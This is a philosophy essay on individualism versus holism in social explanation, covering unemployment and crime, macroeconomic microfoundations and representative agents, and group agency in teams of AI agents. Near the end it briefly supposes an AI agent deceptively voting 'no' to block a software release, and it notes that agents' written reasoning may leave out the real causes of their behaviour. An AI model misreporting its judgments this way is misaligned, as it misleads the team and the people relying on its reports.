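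Ross, in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, replies that Sober's framing misses important aspects of multiple realization, and that multiple realization does cause trouble for reductive explanation in biology. But Sober's cigarette example is enough to show that facts about individuals can explain a particular revolution even if "revolution" has many realizations. To show that social scientists also need the social-level explanation, holists have to identify something it adds.

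### If other people had lost their jobs

Elster wrote that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself", and the political scientist Michael Taylor wanted explanations to be as fine-grained as possible. Jackson and Pettit quote both and reject the assumption behind them, because a more detailed explanation can leave out something that a less detailed one includes.

In their crime example, suppose that 5,000 people lose their jobs and 200 of them begin to steal. A complete individual-level explanation describes how each of the 200 came to do it. We could know all of this and still not know whether crime would have stayed low if different people had lost their jobs. If we learn that crime rose because unemployment rose, we learn that it would very probably have risen in that case too, because those people would have had the same motives and opportunities.

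Jackson and Pettit also give a physical example. Water boils in a sealed glass flask, and the flask cracks. Some particular molecules struck the glass at the point where it broke, but if they had missed, others would soon have done the same. Someone who knows only which molecules struck the glass doesn't know that it was bound to crack.

Jackson and Pettit hold that the individual-level explanation shows how the actual world differs from other ways things could have gone, while the social-level explanation shows what many of those possibilities have in common. They conclude that social-level explanations are indispensable because we sometimes want the second kind of information.

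### Foxes, rabbits and grades

Alan Garfinkel had reached a similar conclusion in 1981 by looking at the questions that explanations answer. He argued that a why-question is contrastive, meaning it asks why one thing happened *rather than* another. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

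Garfinkel's best-known example is a rabbit that a fox has eaten. We could explain this by saying that the rabbit passed within reach of that fox, or that there were a lot of foxes. The rabbit's path explains why this fox, rather than another fox, ate it. But the path is a poor explanation of why the rabbit got eaten rather than surviving, because on another path it would probably have met a different fox.

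Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose each fox independently has a 2 percent chance of catching a given rabbit during a season.

| Foxes in the area | Chance that some fox catches the rabbit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18.29% |
| 99 | 86.47% |
| 100 | 86.74% |

With 100 foxes, removing the one that caught the rabbit would have lowered the risk by only 0.27 percentage points, while removing 90 would have lowered it by 68 points.

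Garfinkel also imagined a teacher who decides in advance to give exactly one A. Mary gets it for writing the most original essay. The originality of her essay explains why she got the A rather than one of her classmates, but even a full account of everybody's essays wouldn't explain why there was only one A. Similarly, if there are 95 jobs for 100 people, differences in skill may explain who is unemployed, but not why five people are.

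An individualist can correctly point out that the teacher is an individual too, and that her decision explains why there was one A. So a contrastive question doesn't always need a social fact for an answer. Garfinkel's examples show only that facts about each member of a group may not explain a feature of the whole group.

### Three conditions for a social-level explanation

Christian List and Kai Spiekermann tried in 2013 to say when social scientists need social-level explanations and when they can do without them. They held that a system requires social-level explanations if it meets three conditions:

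1. We can describe it at an individual level and at a social level, and its social properties supervene on its individual ones.
2. Its social properties are multiply realizable.
3. The causal relations between its social properties are robust, so that they would still hold if different arrangements of individuals realized those properties.

The third condition is meant to answer the exclusion argument. If unemployment consists of people without work, those people seem to do all the causing, and the unemployment rate seems to add nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and Spiekermann reply that a cause is whatever systematically makes a difference, so that the effect occurs if the cause does and not otherwise. The table shows how this applies to the crime wave.

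| | Does unemployment rise? | Do these particular people lose their jobs? | Does crime rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Others lose their jobs instead | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody loses a job | No | No | No |

Crime rises whenever unemployment does, including in the middle row, where the people who actually lost their jobs keep them and others lose theirs. By this test, the rise in unemployment caused the rise in crime, and the particular job losses did not. Ben's dismissal may still have caused his theft, but that is a different effect from the rise in crime.

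The result depends on what would have happened if these people had kept their jobs. If firms across the region had to cut staff, others would have lost theirs instead, as in the middle row. But suppose unemployment rose only because of a fire at one factory. Without the fire, these workers would have kept their jobs and nobody else would have lost one, so the bottom row is the right comparison, and their job losses did make a difference. The third condition therefore isn't quite enough to show that the individual-level facts were not causes. We also need to know that something would have kept the social fact in place if the individual-level facts had been different.

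### Peace between democracies

Political scientists have long noticed that democracies rarely, if ever, go to war with each other. This "democratic peace" meets the first condition if whether a country is a democracy depends on how its citizens and officials behave. It easily meets the second, because Britain and the United States are both democracies with different institutions and people. It meets the third if peace between democracies survives changes of leaders, parties and public opinion. In that case, an account of why one president and one prime minister avoided war in a particular crisis would not show that their successors would have avoided it too.

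The robustness of the democratic peace is hard to establish because there were few democracies before 1945, and many of the later ones were allies against the Soviet Union. The alliance, rather than democracy, may have kept the peace. But an alliance is also a social fact, so this would be a reason to choose a different social-level explanation rather than an individual-level one.

List and Spiekermann's example is the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, where governments failed to agree on a binding treaty. They suggest it failed at least partly because there were so many parties with no common interest. Different negotiators with somewhat different attitudes would have faced the same problem, so a detailed history of who offended whom in the last two days may not explain the failure.

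The Paris climate agreement of 2015 weakens this example. About as many governments adopted it as had failed to agree in 2009, so the number of parties cannot have guaranteed that failure. Perhaps their interests had moved closer together by 2015, or agreement was easier because each government set its own target for emissions. Both would be social-level explanations, but the second suggests that a better proposal might have succeeded in 2009. If a different chair would have made that proposal, the outcome was less robust than List and Spiekermann suppose.

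### When it matters who the people are

Other cases clearly fail the third condition. Suppose four judges on a court of nine favour a law, four oppose it and one is undecided. Many combinations of judges could produce this split, so this case meets the second condition. But the split doesn't determine what happens to the law. We have to know who the ninth judge is and what she thinks.

Unemployment and crime may fail the condition too, although Jackson and Pettit use them as an example of robustness. As *The Temporal (In)Stability of the Unemployment and Crime Relationship* explains, Cantor and Land proposed in 1985 that unemployment affects crime in two ways. It gives people a stronger motive for crime, usually after a delay, and changes the opportunities for it. Greenberg (2001) describes how opportunities might shrink because people without jobs may spend more time at home, which deters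 burglars and makes those people less likely to be robbed or assaulted. The net effect on crime could be small even if both effects are large.

Whether a rise in unemployment increases or reduces burglary could depend on who loses their jobs. Two towns could each lose 1,000 jobs and see opposite results. Suppose that in one town, most of the newly unemployed have savings and live on streets that used to be empty during the day. Their need for money leads to 20 extra burglaries, but their presence at home prevents 50, so burglaries fall by 30. In the other town, they are mostly young lodgers without savings. Their need for money leads to 50 extra burglaries and their presence at home prevents only 20, so burglaries rise by 30.

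But this would not make the individual-level explanation the right one. The share of a town's unemployed who are young and have no savings is still a statistical fact about the town, and its effect might be robust. A more specific social-level explanation may therefore pass the test that the first one failed.

### Can individuals explain the robustness?

An individualist can accept that crime would have risen no matter which people lost their jobs, and then ask why. The likely answer is that *anybody* with no money and an easy chance to steal has an incentive to do it. This explanation is about individuals but not particular ones, so it also applies to the people who would have stolen if Ben had not. Miller allowed for the same kind of explanation when he discussed the executives who switched to stainless steel.

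Jackson and Pettit contrast a social-level explanation with one about particular people, but an individualist can also explain something by saying only that some people or other were in a certain position. "Several thousand people, whoever they were, had no work" is about individuals, and it conveys nearly everything that "unemployment was high" does.

This is a good reply for unemployment, where the social fact is a simple count. Jackson and Pettit's argument shows that we need general explanations, but a general explanation can still be about individuals. The reply is less convincing for the democratic peace. Elected leaders do fight dictatorships, so an individualist can't explain the peace just by saying that any elected leader fears losing votes over a costly war. The explanation also has to include what elected leaders expect of other *elected* leaders, and it is hard to say what an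 election is without mentioning institutions. No simple phrase about "some people or other" covers all democracies, because the people in them are arranged so differently. Multiple realization and robustness therefore make a stronger case for holism together than either does alone.

Erik Weber and Jeroen Van Bouwel object that Jackson and Pettit neglect the purposes for which people want explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber and Van Bouwel argue that practical considerations may decide which information is more interesting. A minister deciding whether to fund a jobs programme wants to know whether crime would have risen regardless of who was out of work. A probation officer wants to know why Ben stole when Anna, who lost her job the same week, did not. Neither kind of explanation can therefore be called better until the question is specified. The objection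 doesn't show that social-level explanations are dispensable, since the minister still needs one.

In another defence of social-level explanations, the philosopher Jones argued in 1996 that they often take less work to establish and are easier to teach. Elster could agree, since he already accepted talk of firms and nations as a second-best when data are lacking. The arguments from robustness challenge him more, because they would apply even if data were easy to obtain.

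### Why stop at individuals?

Some individualists prefer to explain society in terms of individuals simply because individuals are its parts. Holists reply with a regress argument: if explaining by parts is always better, then we should explain what people do by their cells, and what cells do by their molecules. Individualists don't accept that conclusion, so they can't rely on the general principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument is purely negative. It removes a reason for giving up social-level explanations without showing when we need them.

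Individualists can try to stop the regress by claiming that people's reasons are special. Ylikoski calls this "intentional fundamentalism" and reconstructs an argument for individualism from it. On this view, a genuine explanation must start from something already explained or intelligible in itself. Only reasons for action are intelligible in themselves, so social explanations must end with them.

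Ylikoski rejects both premises. An explanation requires only that its starting point be true. A burst pipe explains a wet kitchen floor even if nobody knows why the pipe burst. He also thinks that explanations by beliefs and desires are no better than other causal explanations, even if evolution has made them come naturally to us. Some causes that matter to social scientists don't work through reasons. One is stereotype threat, in which people perform worse because they know of a negative stereotype about their group. Another is competition that eliminates some kinds of organization.

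The argument is weaker against someone who stops at individuals for practical reasons. Ylikoski himself regards intentional action as a flexible stopping point for social science. But if the stopping point is flexible, it can't justify banning explanations that stop before they reach individuals.

### Doubts about levels

Most of these arguments assume that society has an individual level and a social level above it. Ylikoski thinks this picture may be highly misleading. Philosophers took it from debates about mind and brain, and he doubts it suits how social scientists distinguish large things from small ones. A household is large compared with its members and small compared with the housing market. A multinational company is neither above nor below the countries it operates in. He also complains that philosophers argue about how a finished social theory would relate to a finished theory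 of individuals, when neither exists, and that this gives social scientists little practical guidance.

Zahle objects to the picture for a different reason. If individualism allowed only explanations that stay at the individual level, it would exclude most of the people who defend it. Suppose organizers cancel a race because the runners took shelter from heavy rain and, as it continued, decided it was too risky to go on. Most individualists since the 1950s would accept this explanation, even though rain is not at the level of individuals. Many of them also accept explanations that mention people's social roles or the institutions they act within.

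List and Spiekermann's first condition mentions two levels, so these objections apply to it. But their test for robustness needs only a more detailed and a less detailed description of the same situation, not a fixed hierarchy. We ask whether the outcome would have changed if the extra details had been different. A criminologist could describe job losses by the national unemployment rate, by the rate among young men in one district, or by a list of names. If burglaries depend on how many young men in the district are out of work, but not on which ones, then the national rate leaves out a relevant detail and the list of names adds nothing to the explanation of the burglary rate.

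## Microfoundations and the representative agent in macroeconomics

Macroeconomists study totals and averages for a whole economy, such as national output, inflation and unemployment. Since the 1970s, most have held that a sound model must derive these from the choices of households and firms. Elster and Coleman made the same demand for microfoundations in sociology, but macroeconomists turned it into a professional standard. Kevin Hoover (2006), in *Microfoundations and the Ontology of Macroeconomics*, calls this demand the field's reigning ideology.

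Earlier macroeconomists had considered individuals. John Maynard Keynes explained the demand for money partly by speculators who move from bonds into cash when they think interest rates are abnormally low. He added that speculators disagree about what rate is normal, so total demand changes smoothly even though each speculator switches all at once. After the Second World War, his followers explained each of their main equations in terms of individual behavior. But the equations still related one total to another, and economists estimated them from past data.

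### The Lucas critique

The best-known of these relations was the Phillips curve, which showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Many economists inferred that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this inference was mistaken, because the relation in past data depended on what people had expected.

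Lucas imagined producers in many separate markets. Each producer sees the price of their own product but does not immediately know the general price level. If their price has risen relative to others, it pays to produce more. If all prices have risen together, it does not. Since they can't tell which has happened, they assume it is partly each and produce somewhat more. In simplified form:

output = normal output + s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

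Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, so everyone expects 2 percent. The government then decides to aim for 4 percent permanently.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, high-inflation year | 2% | 4% | 1% above |
| Old policy, low-inflation year | 2% | 0% | 1% below |
| New policy, first year | 2% | 4% | 1% above |
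| New policy, once people expect it | 4% | 4% | Normal |

An economist with data collected under the old policy would find a reliable relation between inflation and output, and therefore employment, but that relation would stop holding as soon as people understood the new policy.

The slope s can change too. In Lucas's model it is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 1/2. If a new policy then triples σ², the fraction falls to 1/4 and the same surprise has half the effect on output, because producers learn to attribute more of any price rise to general inflation.

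Lucas accepted that the existing models forecast well over a few quarters, but he objected to using them to compare policies. Another of his examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if firms expected it to be permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five could have about 4.5 times the estimated effect.

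The evidence on how much such relations shift is mixed. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, found sizeable shifts in British and American wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed, above all after 1914 and in the late 1960s. But Olivier Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that the US Federal Reserve's change of policy in October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, though it had a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates.

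Lucas's critique is a good reason to ask what people expect before relying on a relation between aggregates. In List and Spiekermann's terms, the Phillips curve might be robust to changes in who holds which job but not to a change of policy. But the critique doesn't show that only facts about individuals are stable enough to explain anything. Lucas thought economists could predict people's responses only when policy follows a rule that people understand, and such a rule is a social fact.

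### One household for millions

Lucas's followers wanted to build models from things that policy changes would not affect, mainly people's tastes and the available technology. They also wanted every choice in the model, such as how much to work and how much to save, to be consistent with all the others. This is very hard to do for people who differ, so most of these economists used a single household, the representative agent, which receives the whole national income and decides how much the country works, consumes and saves.

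No actual household has the national income to spend. The representative agent can at best summarize what many households do together, and the summary is reliable only if it makes no difference which of them has the money. The economist W. M. Gorman worked out in 1953 when this is so. At prices p, the amount of a good that household i buys must depend on its income mᵢ as follows:

xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p)mᵢ

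The term aᵢ can differ between households, but b, the amount each buys out of an extra unit of income, has to be the same for all of them. Adding up the households then gives

X = Σaᵢ(p) + b(p)M

where M is total income. The distribution of income has dropped out. The condition must hold for every good, and consumption next year counts as a different good from consumption today.

Suppose instead that one household spends 0.9 of any extra income this year and another spends 0.3. The government taxes the first household 100 and gives the money to the second. The first cuts its spending by 90 and the second raises its own by 30, so total spending falls by 60 although total income has not changed. An economist who knew only total income would have predicted no change in spending.

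An example in Hoover (2001), *Does Macroeconomics Need Microfoundations?*, shows that this also undermines the answer to Lucas. Each of two people spends a fraction 1/(1 + α) of their income today and saves the rest, where α measures how patient they are. Let α be 1 for Anna and 3 for Ben, and let each have an income of 100. Anna spends 50 and Ben spends 25, so a representative agent with their combined income of 200 would need an α of about 1.67 to spend the same 75. If the government moves 50 from Ben to Anna, Anna spends 75 and Ben spends 12.5, and the representative agent needs an α of about 1.29 to spend the same 87.5. The representative agent has become less patient, although Anna's and Ben's tastes haven't changed. The supposedly stable taste in the model changes with policy, just as the slope of the Phillips curve did.

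### What individual rationality implies for totals

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that very little about the behaviour of the whole economy follows from the assumption that each person chooses rationally. This assumption alone therefore gives economists little to use in place of the representative agent.

Their result concerns an economy in which people bring goods to market and trade them. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want minus the amount they brought. Adding up everyone's excess demand at prices p gives a function Z(p), which has three properties:

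- It is continuous, so it has no sudden jumps.
- The total value of excess demand is zero, p·Z(p) = 0, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that these three properties are the only general restrictions, as long as prices stay above some small positive level. For any function that has them, there is a possible population of perfectly rational people whose total excess demand is that function. For example, demand for wheat might rise with its price over some range, because a higher price makes farmers richer and they eat more bread. The economy may then have several equilibria, and nothing guarantees that prices will move towards any of them.

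In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Alan Kirman (1992) thinks the representative agent became popular because economists wanted a single, stable equilibrium, which a textbook individual has and a population of such individuals may not. Assuming that people are very similar does not help. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that Debreu's conclusion still holds if everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income.

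The theorem is about which populations are possible, so it doesn't show that actual economies are chaotic. Kirman reports later work in which differences between people make totals more regular. In one example, by Jean-Michel Grandmont, people's tastes are so widely spread that the economy has a single stable equilibrium, even if each person does no more than keep within a budget. The order comes from how tastes are distributed in the population and depends hardly at all on individual rationality.

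### Kirman's objections and the case for a useful fiction

Kirman wanted to give the representative agent "a decent burial". He objected that it has no general justification and that it can respond to a policy differently from the people it represents, as Anna and Ben's representative agent does.

He also objected to using the representative agent's preferences to judge whether a policy is good. Michael Jerison had constructed a case in which two people both prefer situation B to situation A, but a representative agent whose choices match their combined choices prefers A to B. A government that chose policies by this agent's preferences could make everybody worse off.

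Kirman's last objection is that when a representative-agent model doesn't fit the data, the theory of individual behaviour may be wrong, or the mistake may lie in treating a population as one person. For example, total consumption in the United States varied less than economists expected given how income varied, and many concluded that the theory of how people plan their spending was flawed. Richard Clarida then built a model in which people of different ages all follow the theory, and total consumption came out about as smooth as in the data. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy of differing workers and looked for a single household that would behave like the whole economy. They found that this household's tastes would have to be unstable or ones that economists would find bizarre.

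Hoover concludes that representative-agent models are "the simulacrum of microeconomics, not the genuine article". He draws an analogy with the pressure of a gas, which physicists explain by the average effect of many molecules hitting the walls of its container. A representative-agent theorist would instead treat the gas as one enormous molecule, although a single molecule has no pressure. Hoover adds that even the physicists' explanation isn't entirely about individual molecules, because it needs a statistical assumption about how their velocities are distributed.

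Defenders of the representative agent can say that every model simplifies, and that this simplification does little harm when a policy hardly affects the distribution of income. Hoover accepts that this may be true, but then the representative agent has to be justified by how well it predicts, like the older equations it replaced. Its users can no longer dismiss those equations on principle for lacking microfoundations, because their own models lack them too. This seems right, and the defence still holds wherever the predictions are good.

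### How an interest-rate cut reaches households

Economists can now compute models with many differing households, and these models have changed the standard account of monetary policy. When a central bank cuts interest rates, the direct effect is that saving becomes less attractive, so people spend more. There is also an indirect effect, because firms hire more workers to meet the demand and those workers spend their extra pay. In representative-agent models, the direct effect accounts for nearly all of the rise in consumption.

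A representative household plans far ahead and spreads any temporary gain over its whole future. If the interest rate is 2 percent a year and the household plans over an infinite future, it spends only about 50 cents of a $100 windfall in the first three months. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, cite evidence that people actually spend about $25 of every $100 in small government payments within three months. They also cite surveys in which a quarter to a third of American households have almost no money they can easily get at. Some of these households are poor, while others have their wealth tied up in assets that are costly to sell. Their spending responds to changes in their pay but hardly at all to small changes in interest rates.

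In a heterogeneous agent New Keynesian (HANK) model, households differ and firms are slow to change their prices. Kaplan and colleagues gave their households uncertain incomes and two kinds of savings, one easy to withdraw and one costly. They found that the direct effect of a rate cut was always small and the indirect effects far outweighed it. Richer households added little to the direct effect, partly because lower rates also reduce the interest they earn. A follow-up, *A Further Look at the Propagation of Monetary Policy Shocks in HANK*, changed several features of the model and still attributed most of the response to indirect effects.

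The difference between the models matters to a central bank deciding how to cut interest rates. In the representative-agent model, a large, brief cut has the same effect as a small, lasting one if they add up to the same total. In the model with differing households, the large, brief cut can have a larger effect, because it quickly lowers the government's interest bill and the government can pass the savings on to people who will spend them.

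Defenders of the representative agent can point to a result by Iván Werning. Under certain assumptions, the weaker direct effect and the stronger indirect effect exactly offset, so both kinds of model predict the same total rise in consumption. Kaplan and colleagues note that these assumptions don't hold in their model. Even if they did, the two models would still differ on how the rate cut raises consumption, and a central bank that expected people to respond directly to interest rates would not expect consumption to rise less if firms failed to hire.

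### What households would have to know

Models in which households differ brought back a problem about expectations. Most macroeconomists since Lucas have assumed rational expectations, which John Muth proposed in 1961. Under this assumption, people's forecasts match the model's own predictions, so they make mistakes but not systematic ones. This answers Lucas's critique because people in the model change their forecasts whenever policy changes.

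Benjamin Moll, one of the three economists who built the HANK model, now thinks economists should drop the assumption of rational expectations. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Moll (2025) considers someone who wants to forecast interest rates before deciding whether to take out a mortgage. In the model, interest rates depend on how much everyone saves, which depends on how wealth is distributed. A person with rational expectations would therefore forecast the future distribution of wealth across the whole economy, which nobody does.

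The households' problem is so complicated that economists call its mathematical form the "Monster equation", and it is hard to solve even on the best computers. Economists can avoid this by studying only small disturbances, but they then cannot study financial crises, which are among the things they most want to explain. A widely used shortcut is to assume that households forecast a few summary figures, such as average wealth. Moll finds this almost as implausible as assuming they solve the full problem, except in versions where the figures are prices.

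Moll would let households forecast prices directly. Hoover said he did this when saving for his daughters' education, by assuming that future interest rates would be like the average of past ones. But if people in a model always use the same forecasting rule, Lucas's problem returns, because real people may change their rule when policy changes. Moll therefore requires a replacement to be easy enough to compute, to fit the evidence on how people form expectations, and to have people's forecasts respond at least somewhat to changes in policy. He discusses surveys, models of learning and rules of thumb as ways to meet these conditions, and admits that their promise is speculative.

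The dispute was still open in 2025, when *The Economic Journal* published the essay. In a talk that July, Moll told economists that their current practice "makes no sense". *Why the Rational Expectations Hypothesis Does Not Characterize Rational Expectations* argues instead that the hypothesis's basic mistake is to suppose that anyone could know the probabilities of everything that might happen. On that view, simpler calculations would not rescue the assumption.

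### A hurricane nobody noticed

Microfoundations might be incomplete even with a perfect theory of how households forecast. In *Why Macroeconomics does not Supervene on Microeconomics*, Epstein (2014) argues that two economies could be the same in every microeconomic respect and still differ in a macroeconomic one. He counts as microeconomic all the properties of individual people and of the things in close causal contact with them, including the broken refrigerators he used against ontological individualism.

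His example is a small country whose government pays $10,000 to each household that an ordinary storm damages, and $50,000 if the storm is a hurricane of category 2 or above. A storm damages 1,000 homes. It could be an ordinary storm or a category 2 hurricane that does exactly the same damage, and nobody can tell which until a committee reports three years later. People think and do the same things in both cases, but from the day of the storm the government owes $10 million in the first case and $50 million in the second. If the committee reports a hurricane, accountants have to correct the earlier balance sheets.

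Fonseca replies that the microeconomic base must also include institutional facts, which bring the weather into it. But the country has the same compensation law in both versions, so the law can't account for the difference. Fonseca needs to add the storm's category as well. Epstein grants that economists could widen microeconomics in a way like this, but doubts that the result would still be basically about individuals.

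Epstein is right that complete microfoundations would have to include more than people and what they come into contact with. He adds that many financial contracts also depend on distant events, so the hurricane is not an isolated case. Still, the example poses little practical problem for macroeconomists. A debt that nobody knows about doesn't change what anyone buys, and a modeler who wants to include it can add the hurricane to the model.

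### The individualist demand as a rule

Macroeconomists learned a great deal by asking what individuals would do. Asking this led Lucas to expect that the Phillips curve would shift, and led Kaplan and colleagues to look at people's pay for the effects of an interest rate cut. Both cases support Elster's argument that knowing the mechanism behind a correlation protects us from misreading it.

The demand for microfoundations did more harm as a test that every model had to pass. Economists could pass it by including a household that maximizes something, whether or not any real household behaved that way, while they rejected equations about totals that might have predicted just as well. Hoover suspects that they cared so much about the form because they feared that totals like GDP were not real unless they could be traced back to people, a distrust of social wholes similar to Hayek's. But the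 representative agent was itself a total, treated as if it were a single household.

The models with differing households come much closer to what individualists wanted, but they still include a central bank, a tax system and a distribution of wealth. An individualist can accept these by counting the distribution as a fact about individuals and the institutions as part of their situation. This is the weaker individualism that Agassi defended, and it is compatible with Jackson and Pettit's point about unemployment and crime. To predict the effect of a rate cut, a central bank needs to know how many households have no savings, but knowing which households these are would not improve the prediction.

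## Which versions count against group agency in AI systems

Macroeconomists treated millions of households as one agent to make their models easier to solve. Christian List and Philip Pettit think certain organized groups, such as firms and courts, really are agents. Their claim now matters for AI too, because developers run AI agents in teams. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions to complete a task, such as writing and running a program. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of such agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

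### What makes a group an agent

According to List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), an agent has representations of how things are, has goals for how things should be, and can act on its surroundings when the two don't match. A group agent is a collective that itself meets these three conditions. A company might do so by keeping accounts, setting a sales target and cutting its prices when sales fall short. The conditions don't include having a brain or being conscious.

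*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) applies the same conditions to AI systems. On List's view, agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and a company is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social. List mostly compares companies with single AI systems, such as driverless cars. A team of AI agents would combine social organization with electronic members. If agency depends only on how a system works, such a team could in principle be an agent too.

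Many groups still don't qualify as group agents. List excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, workers on strike, and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, because in those cases the individuals remain the agents. AI agents that cooperate on a task therefore don't automatically form a group agent, but disagreement among the members doesn't rule one out.

List argues that social scientists can't make sense of what some organized collectives do without treating them as agents, and that this is a provisional reason to believe they are agents. Economists model firms as maximizing profit, for example, and political scientists modelled the Cold War as a game between two states. But these examples show only that such models are useful, and the argument works only if they are indispensable. The representative household was also a useful model, even though it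 could respond to a policy differently from the people it represented.

### Three agents and one decision

Suppose three AI agents review a software update. They judge whether it fixes a fault (p), whether it is safe to install (q), and whether both are true (p and q), in which case the team will release it.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
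| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority views are not, as with the school trustees. The team could vote only on p and on q and infer the rest, which List and Pettit call a premise-based procedure. It would then release the update, although two of the three agents reject "p and q". If it instead voted only on "p and q", it would hold the update back.

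List and Pettit proved that the problem does not depend on majority voting. They considered four requirements for a procedure that turns members' views on connected questions into group views:

- It works for any combination of members' views, as long as each member's views are complete and consistent.
- The group's views are complete and consistent.
- All members count equally.
- The group's view on each question depends only on the members' views on that question, and in the same way for every question.

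No procedure meets all four, though any three can hold together. List and Pettit prefer to drop the last one by giving some questions priority, as the premise-based procedure does. A developer might instead drop equality and let a lead agent decide everything for the team. The team's views would be consistent, but they would just be the lead agent's, so there would be little reason to count the team as a further agent.

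Under the premise-based procedure, the votes on "p and q" don't determine the team's view of it. Suppose the third agent comes to agree with the second on everything. The vote on "p and q" is still one to two, but a majority now rejects q too, so the team holds the update back. In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, List and Pettit say that the group's judgments supervene "setwise" on the members' judgments, meaning that a group's view on one question depends on the members' views on many.

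They conclude that group agents have a surprising independence from their members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this doesn't follow, and the example supports the objection because the members' answers and the procedure together determine the result, as they do with the trustees. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela, who reviewed *Group Agency*, adds that the members, or at least some individuals, choose the procedure.

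Members can also vote strategically. If the second agent wants to stop the release, it can falsely answer "no" on p. Then p fails, the team holds the update back, and the best explanation of this result includes the second agent's aim. List and Pettit recognize this danger and want groups to be organized so that members gain nothing by voting strategically. Developers might achieve this more easily with AI agents than with people, since they can train or instruct the agents, but they would have to check that it worked.

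### The versions in turn

Ontological individualism is compatible with group agency, and List and Pettit accept both. They call their position methodological individualism, but by this they mean only that group agents involve no mysterious ingredient besides their members. Tuomela uses the same label for the view that all social explanations must be essentially about individuals, and so finds a tension in their book. Most of that tension goes away once we separate the two claims.

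A team of AI agents raises a new question for ontological individualism about who the individuals are. If only people count, the thesis is hard to defend because, as List points out, an AI system's attitudes don't supervene on those of its designers, who only help to cause them. An individualist therefore has to count AI agents as individuals. Even then, the agents' judgments may not settle what the team decides, because a separate program may count the votes. Two teams of identical agents could make opposite decisions if one team's program counted votes on the premises and the other's counted votes on the conclusion. An individualist can add the program to the facts that fix the team's decision, much as one can add Epstein's refrigerators, and none of this counts against group agency.

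The demand for microfoundations doesn't count against group agency either. If somebody says that the team released the update because it wanted to fix the fault, meeting the demand means explaining how the three agents and the voting procedure produced that decision. This supplements the explanation in terms of the team's goal, and in the example it takes only a few lines.

Strong explanatory individualism conflicts with List's argument because it denies that we ever need to treat a group as an agent. Its defenders could still call the team an agent, while holding that facts about its members explain everything it does. Only the version that requires explanations to be about individuals forbids citing the team's goals at all. Against both versions, List can appeal to robustness. If the team would have released the update under many different combinations of votes, its goal may explain the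 release better than the actual votes do. List and Spiekermann give conditions under which this is so, and a team that meets them is a real problem for strong explanatory individualism.

Singularism, the view that only individual human beings are agents, excludes group agents. But it also excludes single AI agents, so it gives no special reason to doubt that a team of AI systems can be an agent. A singularist who wants to allow single AI agents needs a new principle. "Only individuals are agents" isn't enough without an account of what makes an AI system one individual.

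One possible principle is consciousness. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, contrasts List's view with Velasquez's objection that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in conscious minds and that groups have them only in an "as-if" sense. If Velasquez is right, companies are not agents in the full sense, though their employees are. Applied to a team of AI agents, the objection rules out more than a singularist of the revised kind wants. Unless the members are conscious, they too have only as-if intentions, so the objection gives no reason to treat the team differently from its members.

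| Version | Applied to a team of AI agents | Does it count against group agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological individualism | The agents, their relations and perhaps the software between them fix every fact about the team | No |
| Methodological individualism | Researchers should explain what the team does through its agents | No; a rule for research can't show that group agents don't exist |
| Demand for microfoundations | An explanation by the team's goals needs an account of what the agents did | No; it asks for a supplement |
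| Weaker explanatory individualism | An explanation through the agents is always better | Only as the best explanation |
| Strong explanatory individualism | The agents can or must explain everything the team does | Yes, against the claim that we need group agency to explain anything |
| Agassi's thesis about aims | Only individuals have aims, though they can give an institution an aim | Yes, unless an aim that the agents give the team can become its own |
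| Singularism | Only individual human beings are agents | Yes, but it counts equally against each AI agent |

### Do the reasons for stopping at people apply to AI agents?

Weber ended explanations with individuals because he thought that only individuals have motives we can understand. Watkins also ended them there, calling human dispositions a natural stopping place because they are familiar. Neither was writing about AI, so what follows is an inference from their arguments.

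Whether Weber's argument applies to AI agents depends on whether their behaviour means anything to them. If it doesn't, they are like cells, which he thought scientists could explain but not understand. There would then be no more reason to stop an explanation at the agents than at the team or the numbers inside the model. If their behaviour does mean something to them, his argument applies to some extent. AI agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and it can be easy to follow. But it may leave out what caused the behaviour, so reading it is less like understanding a motive than like reading a statement that still needs checking. Weber also wanted interpretations of people's motives to be checked.

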